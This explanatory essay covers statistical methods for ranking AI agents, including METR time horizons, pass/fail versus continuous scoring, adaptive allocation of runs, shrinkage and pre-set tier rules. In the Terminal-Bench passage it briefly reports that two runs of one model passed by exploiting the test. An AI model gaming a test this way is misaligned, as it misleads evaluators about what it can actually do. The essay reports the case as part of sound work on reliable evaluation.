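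Some errors in the horizons affect all models together. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts, or on an estimate when nobody succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. The intervals for individual models widened by 14 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. ErnestScribbler notes that the trend could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

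For the same reason, overlapping horizon intervals do not prove that two models are equal. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was around 6 hours, about half that for Opus 4.6 and just above the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval. But models that attempt the same tasks can be compared task by task, and consistent extra successes by one model would be better evidence of a difference than the two intervals.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal,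 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks are the right way to fix an estimate that has no upper limit. But they make human completion times a problem again, because the times for the new tasks are partly estimates and a week of expert work is expensive to repeat. A horizon of 40 hours would still fall within the 5-to-66-hour interval that METR gave Opus 4.6 in the spring, so the two headline figures alone do not establish how far apart the models are.

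The open-ended additions need human judges. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work is needed. A test can't help rank models if they all fail it or all pass it.

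### What pass/fail scoring discards

METR scores most tasks as successes or failures, as do most agent benchmarks. This makes results from different kinds of tasks easy to combine, but it ignores how well an agent did beyond passing or failing. If the quality of runs follows a bell curve and half the runs pass, an evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many runs to estimate a model's average quality from passes and failures as to estimate it equally precisely from the underlying scores. If the model passes 39 tasks out of 40, the evaluator needs about seven times as many.

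Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested how much this matters by rescoring existing runs. Their clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests. The ten best models separate into three tiers by contest score. Dong and colleagues then counted each of the same runs as a pass if it matched the median human contestant. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and all ten fell into a single tier, although nearly half of all runs beat the median human.

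Partial credit below the human level did not help, because the lost information was about performance above that level. A higher pass mark didn't solve the problem either, because a single mark distinguishes only models whose ability is close to it. Requiring a run to beat the contest winner separated the newest models into two tiers, but it gave 89 percent of the models released by the end of 2025 a zero on every contest.

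They propose a score that starts at 0 for a baseline, reaches 1 for a human or expert reference and continues beyond it:

s = log(J/J_base)/log(J_ref/J_base)

Here J is the measured quantity, such as running time. Scores are limited to the range 0 to 3, and an invalid solution scores 0. If the baseline takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 25, an agent that reaches 50 seconds scores 0.5 and one that reaches 12.5 seconds scores 1.5. The logarithm gives equal credit for each halving of the time.

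Continuous scores sometimes separate models less well than pass/fail scores. On MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, pass/fail scoring split the top ten into four tiers, while the new continuous score gave three because a few extreme results added noise. On a benchmark of software speed-ups, the official continuous score, a harmonic mean dominated by failed tasks, separated none of seven models, while a simple pass mark gave four tiers.

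Pass/fail scores can also hide large differences between models on a single task, as a small new experiment shows. Dong and colleagues ran four models three times each on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests measure a quantity but report only pass or fail. Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On a task about investment portfolios, all of their runs passed, but the typical program from Opus 5 was 10.9 times as fast as the starting version, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models. Across all 13 tasks, continuous scores based on the measurements separated one more pair of models than pass/fail did (p = 0.031), so the evidence that they give a better overall ranking is slight. Two runs of the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed by exploiting the test. Counting them as failures put the model significantly below its official standing on these tasks.

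Errors in the tests can matter as much as the pass mark. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, stricter tests rejected 17.7 percent of the typical agent's repairs that the original tests had accepted. Under the stricter tests, the top tier among 30 agents shrank from 23 agents to 5. The order of agents next to each other in the ranking changed about as much as when the researchers deleted the same share of passes at random.

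Dong and colleagues use the word "tier" more strictly than Prime Intellect. They go down the ranking and start a new tier when a model is significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The test compares models on shared tasks and keeps the chance of any false split, across all pairs, at 5 percent. A new tier does not require an unusually large gap in scores. Ten real entries spaced evenly, 5.7 percentage points apart, formed ten tiers. The number of tiers therefore measures how finely a benchmark can distinguish models, and it rises as the benchmark gets larger.

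Prime Intellect's speedrun avoids the pass/fail problem because it counts steps and has no ceiling at the human record. But it has only one task, so the comparison can't be repeated on others.

### Whether agreement between benchmarks can replace replicates

If independent benchmarks put models in the same order, luck is a less likely explanation for that order. Two benchmarks that ranked four equally good models at random would produce the same order one time in 24.

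Model rankings on these benchmarks partly agree with those in the speedrun. The speedrun and *Beyond Final Scores* have four models in common. GLM 5.2 did best of the four in both, and GPT-5.5 beat Kimi K2.7 in both, though by only six steps in the speedrun. GPT-5.5 also beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Beyond Final Scores* but finished 29 steps behind it in the speedrun. In BixBench3, Kimi K3, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.2 are within 0.02 of each other, while their best speedrun records range from 2,930 to 3,150 steps.

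Disagreement of this kind has two possible causes. One of the results may be lucky, or the tasks may call for different abilities. BixBench3 tells the agent which analyses to perform, whereas a speedrun agent must decide what to try. Replicates are what would tell these explanations apart. The correlation one can expect between two sets of scores is

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability₁ · reliability₂)

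where r_true is the correlation between the models' long-run averages, and a benchmark's reliability is the correlation between its scores and those from an exact repetition. The earlier estimate for the speedrun's 24-hour records was 0.6 to 0.7. With 0.65 for the speedrun and 0.9 for another benchmark, two tests of exactly the same ability would correlate at only 0.76. An observed correlation of 0.5 could come from these reliabilities and a true correlation of 0.65. It could also come from a true correlation of 0.9 and a speedrun reliability of 0.34. Without repeated speedruns, nobody can choose between the two.

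The benchmarks are also not fully independent of one another. *Beyond Final Scores* takes all its tasks from AutoLab. AutoLab, AutoResearchExam and the Terminal-Bench experiment all use the Terminus 2 harness, so a model that works badly in it will look weak in all three. Bespoke Labs checked for this by running Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in two other harnesses, on five tasks for 12 hours, and the two models ranked in the same order. But if the models were equally good, all three harnesses would still rank them in the same order a quarter of the time by chance.

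Results from benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that developers published with their main models. Only a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness as the developer's previous report.

Agreement is more useful as evidence about the habits behind the scores. Prime Intellect gave examples of careful experimenting by the leading models but few counts. Bespoke Labs measured a related habit. It had a language model classify 200 rounds of work from each of nine models and counted the rounds that only tuned the settings of an existing method. The share was lowest for Fable 5.1, at 7 percent, followed by Opus 5 at 7.5 percent and Kimi K3 at 17 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share, 55.5 percent. The three models with the lowest shares are in the same order as in the speedrun, with Fable 5.1 in place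 of Fable 5.

But a model can score high without a low share of tuning. GPT-6 Astra's share was 27.5 percent, and it was nearly level with Fable 5.1 on the leaderboard's measure. Bespoke Labs suggests that the Claude models may do some of their tuning in private tests before they submit, which would make the difference smaller than it looks. The published intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 200 rounds as a random sample even though the rounds share a limited set of runs and tasks.

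Other benchmarks have hardly any results to compare with the final speedrun records. AutoResearchExam stops at 24 hours, but Fable 5 built most of its speedrun lead over Opus 5 after that point. ByteDance Seed's longest runs last three days but include only two models, neither of which is Fable 5 or Opus 5.

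## Study designs that get more from the same compute

Other benchmarks can't replace repeated speedruns, so an evaluator who wants more reliable tiers has to make better use of the runs available. Running each of 18 models three times for a day takes 54 runs and about 10,400 GPU-hours, which cost about $62,000 at the AWS price used earlier. What the evaluator can conclude depends on how the runs are divided among the models and which scores are counted.

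### Choosing on some runs and scoring on others

Prime Intellect used the same day-long runs to choose which run to continue and to supply the 24-hour records, so each record partly reflects the luck that got its run selected. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing on some runs and scoring on others. For example, it could run all 18 models twice, run the six with the best averages three more times each, and report only the averages of the new runs. This also takes 54 runs, and it removes the luck of selection, as METR's re-timing of the best programs does.

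Suppose all 18 models were equally good, with a standard deviation between runs (σ) of 48 steps. The six chosen models would average about 35 steps better than their true level in their first two runs. Averaging all five runs would reduce this error to about 14 steps.

One drawback is that the early runs don't make the final scores any more precise. A good model can also be eliminated by chance. A model that is truly 48 steps better than another will still have the worse two-run average 16 percent of the time. The eliminated models' averages also aren't comparable with the finalists' new ones, because those models may have been eliminated by bad luck.

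For runs that continue past the first day, this separation needs no extra compute. The evaluator can randomly pick which run to continue, instead of choosing the most promising one. Its final score is then an unbiased estimate of what the model achieves in that time, though it comes from only one run. The result will usually be less impressive, and the evaluator will sometimes spend a week on a run that started badly.

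Selected runs are still useful for studying how an agent works. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from scientific papers. They compared it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by averaging eight runs per task. They also showed experts 41 Faraday runs that an automated judge had rated far ahead of its rivals, and the experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them. This shows that the experts often agreed with the judge about Faraday's best work, but Falck and colleagues state that it cannot show whether experts prefer Faraday on average.

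### Adding runs where a boundary is undecided

An adaptive design starts with a few runs of every model, then adds more where it matters which models rank higher and the order is still in doubt. Giving every model the same number of runs uses many of them on comparisons that are already settled. For example, Fable 5's 24-hour record is 230 steps better than Kimi K2.7's, and another run of each would be unlikely to change their order.

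With 54 runs, the evaluator could run each of the 18 models twice and divide the remaining 18 runs equally among the six models nearest a tier boundary. Those six would then have five runs each. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two models' averages, with σ = 48.

| Models compared | Three runs each | Two runs each, plus three more for six models |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the six near the boundary | 39 steps | 30 steps |
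| One of the six and one of the others | 39 steps | 40 steps |
| Two of the others | 39 steps | 48 steps |

Running every model five times would take 90 runs and cost about $41,000 more than the adaptive design, for the same precision at the boundary. The adaptive design leaves the order of the other 12 models less certain, and even at the boundary its improvement is modest. The chance of detecting a true difference of 55 steps between two models chosen in advance rises from 29 to 44 percent.

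If the evaluator places the boundary at the widest gap after two runs, luck has probably widened that gap, and those two runs still make up two fifths of each five-run average. The evaluator can avoid this problem by setting the boundary before the experiment, for example at a fixed number of steps, or by testing the six models on their three new runs alone.

Discarding the early runs in this way raises the standard error back to 39 steps, but it also reduces the number of comparisons. Under Tukey's test, any two averages must differ by 137 steps when all 18 models have three runs each. With three new runs of six models, the required gap is only 112 steps, because there are 15 pairs instead of 153. Using all five runs and still correcting for all 153 pairs would require a gap of roughly 106 steps. Discarding the early runs therefore adds only about six steps to the required gap, and it lets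 the evaluator choose the boundary after seeing those runs.

Checking the results more than once also makes a false claim more likely. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models after two runs each and again after five, and claims a difference if either gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The chance of a false claim is then 8.6 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single check. Medical trials commonly address this by requiring much stronger evidence at the early check. In this example, requiring a gap of 3 standard errors (144 steps) after two runs and 1.97 (60 steps) after five brings the chance of a false claim back to 5 percent.

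*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compares rules for choosing software engineering agents. One of them, successive halving, drops the lower-scoring half of the candidates after each round. It is better suited to finding the best model than to sorting models into tiers, because it stops collecting evidence about the lower boundaries. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested successive halving in a search for good moments to compress an agent's conversation. The researchers evaluated each candidate moment by letting the agent continue from it several times. Successive halving cut the average number of continuations from six to about 3.5. Judged against a selection based on more samples, it found 82 percent of the good moments, compared with 85 percent for the full six.

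Adaptive designs help most when runs are scarce. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) replayed 824 recorded trials of an agent on airline tasks to look for the most harmful failures. With 50 trials, the adaptive rule found 86 percent of the failures a perfect search could have found, weighted by harm, while equal allocation found 25 percent. The advantage shrank as trials were added. But finding failures is easier than ranking models, because a single observation proves that a failure can happen.

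Stopping early once a model's scores look precise is riskier with so few runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing a question or group of questions once the estimate is precise enough. In nine tests, it removed 57 to 97 percent of planned trials, and no overall score changed by more than 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. But each test had about 2,000 planned trials of short tasks, so there were many to cut. With three runs per model, an evaluator who stops when the scores agree will often stop because of luck, for example when all three runs take the same branch.

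Pilditch includes a safeguard for rare successes. When a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, the tool treats the model's interval as five times wider than calculated, so it stops testing later. The speedrun could use a similar rule for models with no record, since an occasional good run may be the most important thing to learn about them.

Adaptive designs also take longer, because the second round can't start until the first has finished. With a commercial model, the provider may change something between rounds. Repeating one reference model in every round would help reveal such a change, but would use a run or two.

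### Pulling noisy averages towards the group

An evaluator can also improve the estimates after the runs are over. Partial pooling treats the models as members of a group and moves each model's average towards the group's average. It moves an average further when fewer runs support it:

adjusted average = m + B · (x − m), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here x is the model's average over n runs, m is the group's average, and τ is the standard deviation of the models' true averages. Statisticians call this movement shrinkage. If the models' true averages differ a lot, or each model has many runs, B is close to 1 and x hardly moves.

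The earlier split of the 24-hour records into luck and lasting differences suggests a τ² of about 3,200 (a τ of 57 steps). Suppose the group averages 3,150 steps and one model averages 3,030 steps over three runs. With σ = 48, B is 3,200/(3,200 + 768), or 0.81. The model's adjusted average is then 3,053 steps. If the 3,030 came from a single run, B would be 0.58 and the adjusted average would be 3,080 steps.

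Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of two models when they have different numbers of runs, as in the adaptive design. If one model has a single run at 3,000 steps, its estimate moves to 3,063. If another averages 3,020 over five runs, its estimate moves only to 3,036. The second model is then expected to do better, although its raw average is worse.

When all models have three runs, the main benefit of shrinkage is that it corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking out extreme scores. It doesn't change the models' order, and it reduces the typical error of each average only from 28 to 25 steps. It also won't separate more pairs of models. A raw gap of 100 steps is 2.6 times its standard error, but shrinkage reduces the gap to 81 steps, which is only 2.3 times the new standard error.

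The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it in *HiBayES* for evaluations with a nested structure, such as repeated attempts at tasks that belong to several fields. They recommend it particularly when an evaluation has fewer than about 20 data points. In their example with an AI agent, which has 165 tasks with ten repeats each, most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 1. The speedrun has only one task and 18 models, so there is much less data to pool and even the estimate of τ would be rough.

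More tasks make pooling work better. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) used five attempts per task to predict how often a model would succeed on all of 60 attempts, and how often on at least one. On a science benchmark with 3,600 tasks, pooling reduced the average error from 13.7 to 1.4 percentage points. On two mathematics collections with 30 to 53 tasks per benchmark, the error fell less, from 12.9 to 4.8 points on one and from 14.8 to 6.6 on the other. The benchmarks also differed in other ways, so the number of tasks may not fully explain the difference. Once there were as many attempts as the measure required, direct calculation was more accurate than pooling.

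*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares pooling with simple intervals and two forms of bootstrap. On a benchmark for agents, pooling gave the most stable results as the amount of data changed. That is encouraging, but an estimate that stays close to the group average will be stable even if it is inaccurate for an unusual model.

The most serious objection to shrinkage in a study of tiers is that it can hide a real outlier. If a model is truly 200 steps better than the group, three runs and B = 0.81 will make it look, on average, only about 161 steps better. The usual reply is that more runs solve the problem, since with ten runs the model would lose only 13 of its 200 steps. An average 200 steps from the rest would also be evidence that the group doesn't follow a bell curve with a τ of 57. The evaluator could then assume a distribution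 with heavier tails, which shrinks extreme averages less, and publish the raw averages alongside the adjusted ones.

Pulling every AI model's score towards one average assumes that the models form one group, so it can blur a real gap between two tiers. A statistical model that allows for several groups avoids this assumption, but 18 noisy averages are probably too few to show how many groups there are.

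Some people also object that the assumed distribution is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues answer that evaluators state the assumption openly, so others can criticise it. That is a good answer if evaluators also show how the results change under other reasonable assumptions.

Their advice on finding equal models is less safe. They treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Suppose one model averages 3,100 steps over two runs and another averages 3,130 over 20. The first model's interval (about 3,033 to 3,167) contains the second's (3,109 to 3,151), mainly because it is based on only two runs. The true difference could still be as large as 100 steps.

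### Comparing two recipes on one seed

Training noise can sometimes cancel out before any statistical analysis, for example when a speedrun agent compares two recipes using the same seed. Prime Intellect reports that several models redesigned their tests to take advantage of this.

Sharing a seed can greatly reduce the number of trainings needed. Suppose variation from the GPUs alone has a standard deviation of 0.0004 (an invented figure), compared with the baseline's total of 0.00134. The difference between two trainings then has a standard deviation of 0.0019 with different seeds but about 0.0006 with a shared seed. To match that precision with different seeds, the agent would need about 11 times as many trainings.

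Using the same seed for both recipes cancels noise only to the extent that the seed affects them in the same way, which is more likely when they differ by a small change than when one is a new design. A recipe could also do well on that seed by chance, so the agent still needs to confirm a promising result on other seeds. This is one reason to keep the official check with eight seeds.

An evaluator could use the same training seeds to compare the final recipes of Fable 5 and Opus 5 very precisely, but this would be little help in predicting either model's next run, because the training seed doesn't control the text the agents write or the ideas they try. Even if providers let evaluators fix the models' sampling seeds, two different models assign different probabilities to each token, so the same random draws would soon lead them to different experiments, and the σ of 48 steps between runs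 would remain.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to small-sample statistics, has no recommendations for intervals that compare two independent sets of results. The reason given is that such data are uncommon in AI evaluation, where compared results often share tasks or seeds. Repeated runs of two agents on one long task do produce independent sets, so evaluators need a method such as Welch's t-test.

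### Setting the tier rule before seeing the scores

None of these designs helps much if the evaluator chooses the definition of a tier after seeing the results. The same 24-hour records could be split into two groups or three, depending on the value of σ, and Kimi K3's place among the leaders depended on the time limit. An evaluator who tries several definitions and reports the clearest result is again picking the luckiest of several attempts.

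A rule for the speedrun could use three new runs of each of the six finalists. A finalist would belong to the top group unless another finalist's average was better by more than 87 steps, the margin from Hsu's comparison with the best at σ = 48. The evaluator would list the top group alphabetically and leave the other models unranked. If all six ended up in the top group, the experiment couldn't separate them. The evaluator would treat unexpected patterns as questions for the next experiment.

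*Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, November 2026) shows the value of reporting a group instead of a ranking. The researchers tested agents on a website that helps scientists run large computations. The agents had to write complete workflows, which are programs that divide an analysis into many jobs. Of 21 open-weight models, 18 ran each task only once. The five best scored between 0.669 and 0.707 on building workflows, and the researchers reported them as a top group without ranking them.

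They also called membership of the group provisional. The sixth model scored 0.624, only 0.045 below the fifth. When they repeated the building tasks with one of the five, deepseek-v4-flash, its average over all trials was 0.083 higher than its first result. Some of that rise may come from the harness used in the repeated trials, which was better at recognising the agents' questions.

Thareja and colleagues give no rule for placing the boundary after the fifth model. The widest gap in their list is between the seventh model, at 0.612, and the eighth, at 0.502, so cutting there would have put seven models in the top group. Neither choice is clearly wrong, so it's better to set the rule before seeing the scores.

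They made good use of their extra trials by repeating the building tasks for Claude, for the two fastest models in the top group, and for the website's default model, because the website had to offer its users one of the open-weight models. With the repeats, deepseek-v4-flash scored 0.091 higher than Kimi-K2.6, the other fast model, a difference chance would rarely produce. For the models they did not repeat, speed may be a better basis for choosing, since response times within the top group differed twelvefold.

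### What a report should disclose

Readers need to see the failed runs as well as the good ones, because they can't find infrastructure errors from averages alone. Thareja and colleagues found 82 faults in their infrastructure that could have changed a score, and 41 of them first looked like failures by the model. In one Claude trial, the harness stopped too early because it failed to detect the agent's question. The score from the automatic checks rose from 0.179 to 0.971 after a fix and a rerun.

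*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks how evaluators chose the number of runs, what difference they could detect, how they handled repeated looks and multiple comparisons, and which analyses they planned in advance. For a study that sorts models into tiers after runs lasting several days, the most important items are:

- **Every run**, including those that crashed, stopped early or were left out, with scores over time and the reason for each exclusion.
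- **The rules for stopping and selecting runs and for forming tiers**, with the date when the evaluator set them.
- **The spread between replicates at the time of the reported result**, or a statement that it is unknown.
- **Any unequal budgets**, including the number of runs, hours, tokens and money for each model, together with a comparison at the longest budget that all the models received.
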